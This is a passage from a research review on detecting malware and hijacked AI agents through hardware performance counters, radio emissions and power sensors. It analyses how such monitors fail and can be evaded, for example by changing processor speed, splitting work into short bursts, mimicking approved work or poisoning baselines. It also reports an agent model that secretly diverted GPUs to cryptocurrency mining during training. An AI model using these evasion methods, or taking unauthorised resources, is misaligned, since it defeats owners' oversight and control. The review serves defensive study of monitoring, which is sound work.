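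The expected inflation from shuffling the runs almost disappeared when Zhou and colleagues averaged 1,000 repeats of a ten-part test, each with new random splits. In single tests, shuffling raised most scores by three to five percentage points and the neural network's by 43, but the network's score of 35.7% without shuffling came from an unlucky split.

The results varied more when the programs were new to the classifier. For the random forest, the standard deviation of the F-measure rose from 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points, so a researcher who runs only one test can easily publish a figure a few points too high or too low.

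The averages from Zhou and colleagues' experiment only weakly support their claim that shuffling runs exaggerates accuracy. The support may be weak because their malware came from just 35 families, so a program kept out of training probably still had close relatives in the training set. Keeping whole families out would be a harder test, and perhaps a fairer one for truly new malware.

The more damaging result is how many ordinary programs the classifiers flagged, even with the sound method. From the random forest's figures in the single test, one can calculate a false-positive rate of about 14.5%. Windows 7 comes with 1,323 executable files, according to Zhou and colleagues, so about 190 of them would trigger an alert. (They give 198, but they reach it by multiplying the number of files by the share of alerts that are wrong, which is a different quantity.)

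Even this result may overstate how well counters distinguish malware from ordinary programs. The ordinary programs had internet access, and those with a window also received simulated typing and mouse clicks, while the malware had neither. Zhou and colleagues say that both groups worked properly and that the network difference didn't affect the counts, but the classifiers could have learned partly from such differences.

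They also list Demme and colleagues among the researchers who tested on programs from the training data. But Demme and colleagues describe testing on new variants and new ordinary apps. The criticism seems to apply only to the 19 of 37 families in their results that had a single variant.

### Harmful work inside an ordinary program

The tests so far mostly check whether a whole program is malware. Zhou and colleagues also tried a harder case. They added code to the text editor Notepad++ to encrypt the files in one folder, as ransomware does. They trained the classifiers on 90% of the malware and ordinary programs, then tested them on the original editor and the modified one.

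Five of the six classifiers detected none of the modified runs. The sixth was right in 51% of its alerts, about what guessing would achieve with equal numbers of clean and modified runs. Zhou and colleagues explain that the editor's own activity hid the encryption. A classifier has to tolerate some variation in every program's counts, and the encryption's effect on the counts fell within that variation.

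Demme and colleagues had a similar problem with rootkits, which hide an intruder by changing what ordinary system commands report. A command that lists files still does most of its usual work when a rootkit removes a few names, so the counts changed only slightly, and detection was worse than for phone malware.

Cache attacks should be much easier to detect, because they typically consist of unusual memory accesses, which counters measure directly. In a typical attack, a program fills a cache that it shares with a victim, then repeatedly checks which of its own data the victim has displaced. The pattern can reveal secrets such as encryption keys. Demme and colleagues trained classifiers on 12 attack threads and 3,872 ordinary ones, and the classifiers found every attack in the test data without a false alert. But the researchers had programmed all the attacks themselves, as versions of one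 technique.

Many similar proposals followed over the next decade. Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed them and found four shortcomings that affected many:

- They don't consider what the reported accuracy would mean in use. Where attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alerts.
- They leave out some of the slowdown that monitoring causes.
- They detect attacks slowly, or don't report how long detection takes. A late alert is of little use if the attacker already has the key.
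- They assume that the attacker runs some version of a published demonstration and makes no attempt to hide it.

The code and data for most of the proposals were unavailable, so Kosasih and colleagues built a detector of the same kind and got results similar to the published ones. They then tested the assumption that an attacker runs the attack as a separate program, by modifying a harmless program to carry it out. The attack still worked, and the counts showed no statistically significant change.

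Kosasih and colleagues conclude that these detectors are not ready for real-world use. The result matters beyond cache attacks because the counters here measure the very part of the processor that the attacker exploits. If a harmless program's normal activity can hide even these attacks, it can probably hide actions that have a smaller effect on the hardware.

### Do newer studies avoid these faults?

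*Hydra* (Propp and Zahedi, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Its detector, also called Hydra, is also meant to deal with the shortage of counters. A detector that counts only branches may miss malware that stands out in its cache use, so Hydra divides a program's run into three slices and can count different events in each. With 11 possible sets of events, there are 11³ = 1,331 ways to assign them to the three slices, and Hydra learns from training data which ones work best. Five kinds of classifier score each slice, and Hydra combines the scores.

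Propp and Zahedi used about 5,000 malware programs from a public collection and about 19,000 recordings of ordinary software on an AMD processor. They put all recordings of a given benchmark program in either the training set or the test set, so the classifiers had not seen the test programs. They split the malware by discovery date, so the detector trained only on malware discovered before the malware in the test set. Ordinary software made up 90% of the test set, which is closer to normal use than an even split.

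| Detector | Malware caught | Ordinary samples flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 99.7% | 3.1% | 77.5% |
| Best fixed set of events | 99.5% | 7.9% | 57.8% |
| Worst fixed set of events | 99.6% | 22.5% | 32.4% |

Among 1,000 samples, 100 of them malware, Hydra would catch nearly all the malware and wrongly flag about 28 of the 900 ordinary samples. The best fixed set contained two events, branches and mispredicted branches. A set of six events flagged 22.2% of ordinary samples, almost as many as the worst set. For a monitor with few counters, choosing the right events seems to matter more than adding more of them.

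The test's main weakness is that nearly all of its ordinary software came from benchmark suites, which engineers use to load a processor or a database in a controlled way. The classifiers may have learned to tell benchmarks from everything else. Zhou and colleagues used browsers and other everyday Windows programs, so Hydra's lower false-positive rate doesn't mean the problem has become easier.

The two groups of recordings also differ in when they start. Propp and Zahedi cut long benchmark recordings into many samples, most of which start in the middle of a run, while the malware recordings appear to start when the program does. Any program behaves distinctively while starting up, so the classifiers could have used signs of startup to identify malware.

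The Hydra paper also checked its malware labels with ClamAV, a free scanner that recognises known files. This is sensible, but it probably means ClamAV could already detect most of the malware in the test. The results therefore don't show how well Hydra would find malware that ordinary scanners miss.

Propp and Zahedi calculated Hydra's results from recordings. They ran each program four times to cover all 21 events, then worked out what each schedule would have detected. A live version would have to switch which events it counts during a run. Strand found this switching slow on his system, but Hydra needs only two switches per run, so the delay may not matter much.

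*On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy. It went online in August 2026 but comes from a 2024 conference, so it predates Hydra. It compares 18 kinds of classifier on 3,700 malware samples and 3,700 samples of ordinary software. A random forest was right 98.3% of the time with 16 events, 95.6% with four and 89.2% with two.

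These figures are hard to interpret. Zeraatkar and colleagues used 70% of the samples for training and 30% for testing, but they don't say whether samples from the same program could appear in both sets. They also give no false-positive rates. Their processor couldn't count 16 events at once, so on many machines a live monitor could at best match the four-event result.

One of the simplest classifiers in the comparison used a rule based on a single event and was right 84% of the time. The malware and ordinary samples must therefore have differed in some crude way, perhaps in how much work they did. A monitor could not rely on such a difference outside the experiment. Of the newer studies, Hydra is the better test, but it doesn't show how often a detector would flag the varied software on a normal computer.

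### Mining and bulk encryption

Counter-based detection has reached at least one widely used product. Intel offers it as Threat Detection Technology, and Microsoft announced in 2021 that Defender for Endpoint, its security software for organisations, would use it against cryptojacking, in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computer. According to the companies, a machine-learning model looks for the pattern of mining in data from the performance monitoring unit and alerts Defender when it finds it. They say disguising the miner's code doesn't prevent detection, because the detector responds to how the code runs. Intel also promotes the technology for detecting ransomware.

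These are the vendors' claims. None of the academic studies above tested the product, so their error rates can't be applied to it. Its use in Defender is also not evidence that the method can detect malware in general.

Cryptocurrency mining suits the method unusually well. A miner repeats one calculation for hours, which few ordinary office programs do. Its readings therefore look much alike, and a detector can collect thousands of them before raising an alert. A miner also has to use a lot of processor time to do much harm, because processor time is what it steals. By contrast, a program that copies a password file and sends it away may need only a fraction of a second of ordinary work.

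Even here, the counts can only show that the machine is mining. They would be the same if the owner had installed the miner on purpose.

Ransomware that encrypts thousands of files also repeats one calculation for a long time, but backup and disk-encryption software do this every day. Zhou and colleagues point out that no hardware event records who owns the encryption key. Zeraatkar and colleagues describe an earlier ransomware detector that learned a system's normal behaviour and raised a false alarm when harmless software computed heavily. A ransomware detector probably also needs records of file activity to show that a program is overwriting documents it didn't create.

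### What carries over to agents

None of these studies tested agents, so what follows is inference. Agents constantly write new programs, and a coding agent may write a script, run it once and delete it. A detector would therefore have to judge programs that were not in its training data, as in the stricter tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Propp and Zahedi.

A detector checking an agent's commands would also have much less time than the detectors in these studies. Propp and Zahedi discarded malware that ran for less than ten seconds, and Zhou and colleagues used only programs that could run for a minute. Hydra reads its counters every 10 milliseconds, and most of the text searches in Hong's study would have ended before the first reading. A detector could combine readings from many commands, but then a single harmful command would make up only a small part of the total, as the reused code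 fragments did in Tang and colleagues' browser test.

A separate anomaly detector for each command seems more practical than one classifier for all of them. Tang and colleagues built a model for each program and mostly got better results for the program whose inputs varied less. A project's test suite is therefore a good candidate, but the Python interpreter is not, because almost any pattern of counts can be normal for some script. This approach might work for a few stable commands but reveal little about the scripts an agent writes itself, which most need checking.

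A hijacked agent resembles the modified text editor more than a typical malware sample, because the harmful step runs among legitimate commands. The Notepad++ test and Kosasih and colleagues' modified program suggest that a detector trained on whole harmful programs would do badly on hijacked agents.

Anyone testing a detector on agents could easily repeat the data-splitting mistake. Fifty replays of one recorded session are effectively fifty runs of the same program, so they should all go in either the training set or the test set. A stricter test would also keep whole tasks and frameworks out of training. The harmful and harmless sessions should use the same frameworks, because each framework affects resource use differently. If most of the harmful sessions came from MetaGPT and most of the harmless ones from CAMEL, a classifier could score very well by learning to recognise MetaGPT.

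Counters seem most promising for a narrow task that already suits them, which is finding long, heavy computation that nobody asked for. If an agent installed a software package with a hidden cryptocurrency miner, the host's processor would stay busy while the agent waited for the model, when it is normally almost idle. Detecting this might take only a count of instructions during the waits and a list of the jobs that are supposed to be running, without a trained classifier.

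## Does a physical signal read from outside the machine work better?

The closest direct experiment on agents is in *ClawGuard* (May 2026), which describes a monitor that uses two radio receivers to measure the electromagnetic emissions of the machine where an agent's tools run. The monitor doesn't use performance counters, so its results can't show that counters would catch a hijacked agent. They are still relevant because emissions and counts both come from activity in the processor and memory. The radios also avoid the main weakness of counters, which is that the reading usually passes through the host's own kernel.

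The researchers, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, assume that an attacker has hijacked an agent and then taken over the host's operating system, so nobody can trust the host's logs or kernel records. But a receiver beside the case is an out-of-band monitor, meaning it runs no code on the host and takes no data from its software, so controlling the kernel doesn't let the attacker change what the receiver recorded. The researchers also assume that the attacker can't touch the receivers, change the hardware or jam the receivers with a transmitter.

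### From radio emissions to a verdict

A chip's power use changes with the work it does, roughly as follows:

power ≈ switching activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Switching activity is how much of the circuitry changes state in each clock cycle, and capacitance determines how much charge each change moves. As the current varies, the circuit board's wiring and attached cables act as weak antennas. A receiver picks up the combined emissions of the processor, memory and other parts, along with background noise.

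The monitor tries to recognise "skills", which are named actions that last several seconds, such as analysing a database or compressing old logs. A skill is roughly one large tool call. Each has its own mixture of calculation, memory traffic, storage access and waiting, and it lasts long enough for that mixture to show in the radio signal. The monitor works in six steps:

1. Reception: two general-purpose radios, placed about 2 centimetres from the case, each take 20 million samples a second. One is tuned to a frequency that should follow the processor, the other to one that should follow memory.
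2. Windows: a coarse window of 20 seconds covers one skill. Inside it, a fine window of half a second starts every quarter of a second, which gives 79 overlapping fine windows. A harmful step may last only a second or two, and averaging over all 20 seconds would dilute it.
3. Features: software turns each fine window into 320 numbers. They describe the signal's strength at different frequencies, the shape of its spectrum, the timing of bursts, and how closely the two radios' signals vary together.
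4. Drift correction: software rescales the features within each round of recordings, subtracts the effect of temperature, and keeps the 65 to 80 most informative features.
5. Classification: a random forest of 500 trees labels each fine window as background, normal or attack.
6. Decision: the fine windows vote or pool their scores, and the monitor flags the whole recording if the evidence for an attack is strong enough.

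### The main result and its replication

In the main test, the monitor classified 11,800 recordings from a laptop, of which 1,650 contained attacks. It detected every attack and wrongly flagged about 118 of the 10,150 normal recordings (1.16%).

A smaller test of the fine-window method gave weaker results than the main test. Four versions of the detector caught between 83% and 86% of the attacks. Judging each 20-second recording as a whole did worse, catching 55% in a pilot with a single type of attack. *ClawGuard* does not explain why the smaller test's results were weaker than the main test's.

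The main result also depends on a questionable choice of frequency. The original detector relied mostly on signals around 1.8 gigahertz, where the researchers had tuned the processor radio because of the processor's nominal clock speed. They later measured emissions from 1 to 3,000 megahertz while the machine was idle, calculating heavily or using memory heavily. They found that part of the 1.8-gigahertz signal came from the governor, the software that raises and lowers the processor's speed. When they fixed the speed, idle and busy periods looked much the same at that frequency.

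The main result is still meaningful, since a governor responds to real work. But the attacker in this scenario has root access and could switch off the detector's strongest clue by changing the governor's settings.

The researchers then repeated the experiment at 80 and 800 megahertz, where the survey had found processor and memory activity easier to tell apart. The monitor classified 88.3% of recordings correctly. It caught 90.3% of the attacks but recognised only 70% of the idle recordings. The new data contained only attack skills and an idle machine, so these figures don't show whether the monitor can distinguish attacks from ordinary agent work.

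The published percentages are consistent with the monitor correctly classifying 84 of 93 attacks and seven of ten idle recordings. If so, labeling every recording an attack would have been right 90.3% of the time, slightly more often than the monitor. The replication suggests that the new frequencies can help distinguish a busy machine from an idle one, but it doesn't test whether they can distinguish an attack from legitimate work, which an owner needs to know.

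### Why attacks were easier to detect than skills were to name

The researchers also tested the system on identifying ordinary skills. Its macro-F1, the average over all classes of the F-measure used in the malware studies, was 0.894 with three skills and 0.146 with 16. Random guessing among 16 skills would score about 0.06.

Some pairs of skills were much easier to separate than others. A classifier choosing between building a software release and compressing logs scored 0.956, but the score for database analysis and video streaming was 0.435, no better than chance. Of the 120 possible pairs, only 12 scored above 0.80, and 37 scored below 0.55. Skills that use the machine's resources in similar proportions produce similar emissions, whatever their purpose.

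Detecting an attack can still succeed when identifying the exact skill fails, because the classifier only has to separate attacks from harmless skills, and mistakes within either group don't affect the result. For example, if it mistakes database analysis for video streaming, it names the wrong skill but still correctly reports that there is no attack.

The classifier was also trained on examples of the attacks it was meant to detect. In most tests, the researchers held back whole rounds of recordings, so the detector faced new recordings of familiar attacks. They report no test that held back a whole type of attack. Anomaly detectors, which learn only from normal activity, performed close to chance because ordinary skills were too varied and many attack windows resembled them. A new type of attack would therefore probably evade this monitor much more often than the attacks in the catalogue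 did.

The detector's results may partly reflect when each recording was made. In the set of 16 skills, the features carried about 18 times as much information about the round of recording as about the skill. In the smaller detection test, the ordinary skills and the attacks came from separate sets of recordings, which may have differed in temperature or background radio noise. Drift correction should reduce this effect, but the published tests don't show that the correction removes it.

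Classifiers transferred poorly to other data. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, a classifier trained on one run scored zero on another. On a mix of ordinary skills from one collection and attacks from another, a simple detector was 99.3% accurate but caught none of the 11 attacks. The ordinary collection had 1,529 recordings, so labeling everything harmless would have given the same accuracy.

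### What a real deployment would need

The tests labelled and aligned the radio data using the start and end times that the agent software recorded for each skill's active period. A compromised host couldn't be trusted to supply these times, so in real use they would have to come from a trusted schedule. But an agent waits for the model for unpredictable periods, so a schedule made in advance would often be wrong by several seconds. Nobody has tested how much accuracy the monitor loses when its windows are misaligned.

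Besides flagging attacks, the full design would turn the radio signal into a sequence of skills and compare that with the intended workflow. If the approved sequence is "query the database, summarise, send an email" and the recovered sequence has an upload after the query, the comparison counts the upload as an insertion. It also counts missing, swapped and reordered skills, with a smaller penalty for confusing two skills that have similar emissions. The researchers leave a large-scale test to future work. With a macro-F1 of 0.146 for 16 skills, the recovered sequence would contain so many mistakes that a real insertion would be hard to pick out.

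The comparison also needs a trusted record of the intended workflow, stored where the host can't alter it. A company could write this record in advance for a report that an agent prepares the same way every night. A coding agent chooses each command after reading the result of the last one, so no complete list exists when it starts. The owner could add each step as the model requests it, but a step caused by a prompt injection would then be recorded as intended.

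*ClawGuard* discusses attackers who know about the monitor but doesn't test any. They could make a harmful program's emissions resemble those of an approved skill, split the work into bursts shorter than half a second, or change the processor's speed. They could also jam the receivers by using the host's output pins as a crude transmitter. *ClawGuard* says a monitor should report jamming as a degraded signal, never as a clean result. It acknowledges that the monitor may not detect a harmful program whose emissions match an approved skill's.

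### Physical monitoring suits fixed routines

Much of the earlier work on physical monitoring concerned industrial controllers and other devices that repeat a few tasks. *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption* (2018) notes that these methods are much harder to apply to general-purpose computers, whose use varies more. *Detecting Code Injections in Noisy Environments Through EM Signal Analysis* (2022) notes that some of the high accuracy came from controlled laboratories. Both problems apply to agents, since they run varied work on ordinary computers.

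An experiment on a GPU shows how well the approach can work when the permitted jobs are few and known. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a scenario in which an operator declares what a GPU does, and an inspector wants to know whether it is also secretly training a model. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. Kimpson clamped a current sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity.

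Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of the declared work. It then monitored the GPU while short periods of training alternated with text generation. It detected all 188 training periods, usually within about three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The same type of method failed in *ClawGuard*, probably because an agent's legitimate work can include almost any program, while Kimpson's declared work came from one small model in three modes.

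Even in this favourable setting, the detector's accuracy depended on what the reference recordings contained. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. An inspector would notice that error. Including forbidden work in the recordings is worse, because the detector then raises no alarm when that work runs.

The detector set its alarm threshold so that 5% of 340 five-second windows of declared work would exceed it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, they made up just over 5% of the enlarged set, and the threshold rose to their level. The detector then missed every window of the hidden training run that most resembled declared work, and raised fewer alarms than before. An attacker who already controlled an agent's host when the owner recorded the baseline could cause the same kind of failure. Recording over several days also matters, because a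 reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same text-generation work on other days.

### How external signals compare with counters

| | Performance counters | Radio beside the case | Current sensor on a power cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can falsify a reading | Anyone who controls the software that collects it | Someone who can reach the receiver or jam it | Someone who can reach the sensor |
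| What it measures | Chosen events, such as completed instructions | Combined emissions of many components | Combined current of one device |
| Smallest unit it can normally identify | A process | The whole machine | The whole device |
| Extra equipment | None | About $1,500 per monitor | A sensor and a recorder |
| Main calibration problem | Changes in software and processor model | Changes in position, temperature, machine and day | Changes in declared work and from day to day |

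The clearest advantage of an external signal is that its readings don't pass through the monitored machine's kernel. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2018) calls counters hard to spoof because they are part of the processor, but their readings pass through the kernel, and an attacker who controls it could alter them. That attacker can influence an external signal only by changing what the machine does.

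*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that four ways of disguising the physical signal of AI training on a GPU slowed the training by 28% to 69%. Sending a monitor old counter readings, by contrast, takes hardly any extra work.

Reading a signal from outside the machine doesn't seem to be more accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp used an electrical current sensor to sort a GPU's work into training, running a model and non-AI computation, and were right 97% of the time. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of a GPU's own readings, such as temperature, power and memory use, and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. The tests differed too much to rank the two methods, but both could identify broad types of work. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs special hardware to protect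 the readings from an operator who controls the machine, while Gargiulo and Kulp's needs someone to install and guard a sensor.

#### Detail

Counters have an advantage when the question is how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that very different amounts of work can use the same power, because the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage. They calculate how much work an operator could hide:

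hidden operations ≤ (range of energy the declared work could plausibly use + uncertainty in other power use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

If the declared job could plausibly use anything from 100 to 150 joules, an operator who completes it with 100 can use up to 50 more for hidden work and keep the meter reading within the plausible range. The machine also needs enough spare time to do the hidden work.

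Kimpson and colleagues found from measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs that, in the worst case, a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity over the period. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41%. Letting the inspector rerun the declared work and adding other restrictions reduced the limit to 5.9%. An instruction counter avoids this problem because it counts instructions regardless of the energy they use. If its reading is trustworthy, it is a better check than a power meter on whether a forty-second test run did its usual amount of work.

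External sensors can monitor some parts of the machine that processor counters mostly miss. An agent that browses the web or sends files may leave the processor almost idle while the network card is busy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, placed a probe near a server's network card and tried to identify seven kinds of attack traffic, such as port scanning and flooding, while ordinary visitors used the site. Their classifier reached a macro-F1 of 80.67% over eight classes, the seven attacks and normal use. The signal combined all the traffic and contained no packet contents, so an agent that uploaded one confidential file at an ordinary speed would be much harder to recognise than a flood of requests.

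#### Attribution to a process

A radio receiver beside a laptop picks up a single signal that mixes the agent's test run with anything else running, such as a software update or a video call. Software on the laptop can keep separate counts for each process, but those counts are reliable only if the kernel has not been compromised.

In *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) separated the emissions of the four cores in a Raspberry Pi. They scanned the chip for about ten hours to find positions where a tiny coil picked up one core with little interference from the others. Their detector then distinguished an unfamiliar program from four familiar ones almost perfectly on every core. But they tested only one unfamiliar program, fixed the processor's speed, and had to place the probes inside the case. They exclude laptops and other general-purpose machines from their intended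 uses.

Even a separate signal for each core would not identify a process, because cores keep switching between programs. An external monitor would have to infer which program was running from the signal alone, whereas the kernel already has that information.

#### Cost and use in a data centre

An external monitor uses none of the host's processor time, but it needs extra equipment and much more storage. *ClawGuard*'s two radios produce about 80 megabytes of raw data a second, or nearly 7 terabytes a day. Processing the signal as it arrives cuts storage to about 50 gigabytes a day. A counter monitor that stores a few totals for each tool call would need a tiny fraction of that. Reading counters can slow a program considerably, though. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that collected detailed GPU counts with a debugging tool and added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

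*ClawGuard* calls a distance of 2 centimetres practical for equipment in racks, but it tests only a laptop and a Raspberry Pi. A server in a data centre may run dozens of virtual machines, with more servers above and below it. The receiver would pick up all of them, and the agent might account for very little of the signal. Measuring power for the whole building is coarser still. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its method on synthetic data because real recordings weren't available, and it looks for large training runs, which use far more power than an agent's shell commands.

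A cloud provider has the physical access needed to install a sensor in its data centre, but it often has little need for one because it can usually read the counters from the hypervisor without buying any radios. Its customers usually have neither physical nor hypervisor access. External sensing makes more sense for an inspector who doesn't trust the provider, or for an organisation with a few important machines of its own that run a fixed set of tasks.

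An owner can use both counters and an outside signal. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power use reported by software with readings from an ordinary smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The owner of an agent's host could similarly compare counts with a plug's readings. If the counters showed an idle machine for an hour while the plug showed heavy power use, the owner would have good reason to distrust the counts, or to look for a GPU or other device that they don't cover. A plug is far too coarse to check a single file search, but an attacker who has taken over the kernel can't edit its readings unless the plug sends them through the host.

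## What can low-level signals not show about an agent's behaviour?

An agent that deletes a folder of old test results may use the same command as one that deletes a folder of customer records. Only the folder's name differs, and the processor does much the same work in both cases. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a low-level signal records and what the activity means. Making the counters more accurate or tamper-proof would not close this gap.

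### Different actions can give similar counts

Zheng and colleagues, who built AgentSight, write that a system-call monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. A counter monitor has even less information, because it doesn't receive the file names and network addresses that system calls provide.

Hardware counters are least likely to reveal harm that lies in a small detail. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a login module, and a prompt injection makes it add one line that accepts a secret password. The agent edits the file, compiles the project and runs the tests, as it would have done without the injection. The extra line probably changes the instruction count by much less than the count varies between two builds without it.

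In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) conclude that the claim is closer to myth than fact. They criticise earlier researchers for treating correlation as causation. Those researchers had found hardware events that predicted malware, but had not explained why the events should have anything to do with harm.

A detector can work without explaining the activity it flags, as long as that activity remains correlated with harm. If most programs that encrypt ten thousand files in an hour are ransomware, an alert for heavy encryption is useful even though encryption is often harmless. Such correlations are probably weaker for agents, because agents use the same few tools for harmless and harmful work.

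### One action can give different counts

The same behaviour can also produce different low-level signals. When a simple program counts how many numbers in a list exceed a limit, the processor can mispredict far more branches if the list is shuffled than if it is sorted, even though the numbers, the code and the answer are the same. The software around an action also affects the signals, as Hong found when different frameworks carried out similar tool calls.

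Zhou and colleagues compared counter readings from a physical computer with readings from a virtual machine on the same computer. They ran two standard benchmark programs ten times each in both settings, then calculated how closely the two sets of readings for each event rose and fell together. No event had a perfect correlation, and most had low ones.

The experiment suggests that an owner shouldn't expect a detailed pattern recorded on a physical machine to appear unchanged in a virtual one. It doesn't show that the total for a forty-second command would change much, because a perfect match is a very strict standard and a short delay in one recording can lower the correlation even if the totals agree.

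Variation in an action's counts also makes it harder to tell that action from others. Suppose a project's test run completes between 150 and 210 billion instructions, depending on how much of the project it has to rebuild. The monitor has to accept any count in that range. If today's run needs 160 billion and a hijacked script adds 30 billion, the total of 190 billion looks normal.

### The right file, sent to the wrong person

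Suppose an agent has to email a salary spreadsheet to the company's accountant. In one session it sends the file correctly, but in another it picks the wrong entry from the address book and sends it to a former employee with a similar name. Both times, the same mail program reads the same file, encrypts it and passes it to the same mail server, and only the few bytes of the recipient's address differ.

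Bayes' rule gives the effect of a counter reading on the probability of a mistake:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the reading if the recipient is wrong ÷ probability of the reading if the recipient is right

Suppose an agent sends one email in 100 to the wrong person, and the monitor records about 40 million instructions for one email. If 20% of misdirected emails and 20% of correctly addressed ones produce that reading, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that this email went to the wrong person stays at 1%.

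Counting more hardware events or sampling them more often does not help detect a mistaken email if the full set of readings is just as likely for a correct one. A mail log could be much more useful. Suppose 1% of emails are mistaken, and that 90% of mistaken emails but only 3% of correct ones go to an address the company has never used. A new address then has a likelihood ratio of 30, which raises the probability of a mistake from 1% to about 23%.

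The ratio for the counts would rarely be exactly 1. The wrong address might be longer, for example, and take slightly more work to process. But a ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability only from 1% to 1.1%, which is too small a change to act on.

### An upper limit on what counts can reveal

The same reasoning works for any action. Let *H* stand for whether a session was harmful, *A* for the action the machine executed, and *C* for the counts. Suppose the counts depend on harmfulness only through the action. In other words, once the action is known, learning whether it was harmful would not change the expected counts:

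P(*C* | *A*, *H*) = P(*C* | *A*)

The probability of a reading in harmful sessions is then a weighted average over the actions that such sessions contain:

P(*C* | *H*) = sum over all actions *a* of P(*C* | *a*) × P(*a* | *H*)

Counts can therefore separate harmful sessions from harmless ones only if the two groups contain different mixtures of actions, and only if those actions produce different counts. Here is an invented example:

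| Kind of work | Harmless sessions | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Light work, such as sending a file | 99.9% | 80% |
| Hours of heavy computation | 0.1% | 20% |

Suppose 1% of sessions are harmful and the counts always distinguish light work from heavy. A reading of heavy work raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 67%, which justifies an investigation. A reading of light work lowers it to about 0.8%. Four-fifths of the harmful sessions involve only light work, so even accurate counts make them look slightly safer than average.

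Information theory expresses the limit as an inequality:

I(*H*; *C*) ≤ I(*H*; *A*)

Here I(*H*; *C*) is the mutual information between harmfulness and the counts, which is how much the counts reduce uncertainty about harmfulness on average. The inequality means that the counts cannot carry more information about harmfulness than the action does. A better classifier can't overcome this limit, because its only input is the counts.

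A better monitor would overcome this limit only in some cases. In the email example, the recipient's address is part of the action, so a mail log could recover it even though the counts lose it. But suppose an agent deletes a database a few hours after its owner withdrew permission. The same command would have been legitimate the day before, so even a record of every instruction in the deletion would not show that it was wrong unless somebody also checked the permission.

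The condition fails if something connected with the harm affects the counts other than through the action. For example, an intruder who makes an agent send a file may also be running a password-guessing program on the same machine. That program could fill the shared cache and raise the mail program's cache-miss count, so the counts would carry information that the action "send this file" does not. The condition holds again if we define the action as everything the machine executed, but then the monitor has detected the password guessing and still can't recognise a harmful email.

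Experiments can also break the condition by accident. This may have happened in *ClawGuard*, where the attacks and the ordinary skills in one test came from separate sets of recordings.

The limit above applies to counts read alone, and comparing them with a log can reveal more. Suppose half of all sessions involve ten minutes of heavy work and half of all logs list a ten-minute job, with both rates the same for honest and false logs. Neither fact alone can then identify a false log. But if the work and the log entry always occur together in honest sessions and never in dishonest ones, checking both separates the sessions perfectly. The separation would be less clean in real sessions, but this is the main reason to compare counts with a log instead of searching the counts for signs of harm.

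### What different behaviours would leave in the counts

The table applies this reasoning to seven things an agent might do. No one appears to have tested counters on agents doing any of them, so every judgement about agents is an inference.

| Behaviour | Likely signal in the host's counts | What the counts don't show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency on the processor | Hours of steady, repetitive work | Whether the owner wanted it | A commercial product uses this signal on ordinary computers |
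| Encrypting many files | Sustained work, possibly with more cache misses and mispredicted branches | Who holds the key | Tested on ransomware |
| Running a long computation without reporting it | Activity with no matching log entry | What the computation was for | Inferred; a related test used a GPU's power supply |
| Deleting the wrong folder | A short burst, much like deleting the right one | The folder's name and value | Inferred |
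| Sending a small amount of data | Little or nothing above background activity | The content and the recipient | Inferred |
| Misusing a valid permission | The same as for permitted use | The limits the owner set | Inferred |
| Changing something on a remote service | A brief request, then waiting | What the service did | Inferred |

Detecting cryptocurrency mining is the best-supported use of these counters. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) studied the idea, and Microsoft says the detector based on Intel's counters is on by default when Defender Antivirus is running. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, diverted GPU capacity to mining without permission during its training.

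The processor's counters would probably have helped little in that case, because the mining used GPUs, and GPUs on a training server are supposed to be busy anyway. The team's first warning came from a cloud firewall, which flagged unusual traffic from the servers. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their other records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

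A log of tool calls might have missed the mining too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checkable promises about what an agent will do, such as which hosts it may contact. It notes that this check would miss GPU use that no tool call started. Hardware evidence could help, but it would have to come from the GPU or its power supply.

*Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) compares the WannaCry ransomware with one harmless program. WannaCry produced clear spikes in cache misses and mispredicted branches, which the paper attributes to its encryption loops. This comparison doesn't show that the same spikes would distinguish ransomware from a backup tool that also encrypts files in bulk. *POSSE* (2021) used a harder comparison that included file compression as a deliberate false signal.

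To separate ransomware from ordinary disk encryption, *RAPPER* (2020) proposes checking the program's privileges as well as its counts, since most popular disk-encryption tools need administrator rights. Privileges add information that the counts lack, but they would be a weak guide to whether an agent is doing what its owner wants, because an agent with administrator rights could encrypt the wrong disk, and one without them could be making a backup that its owner requested.

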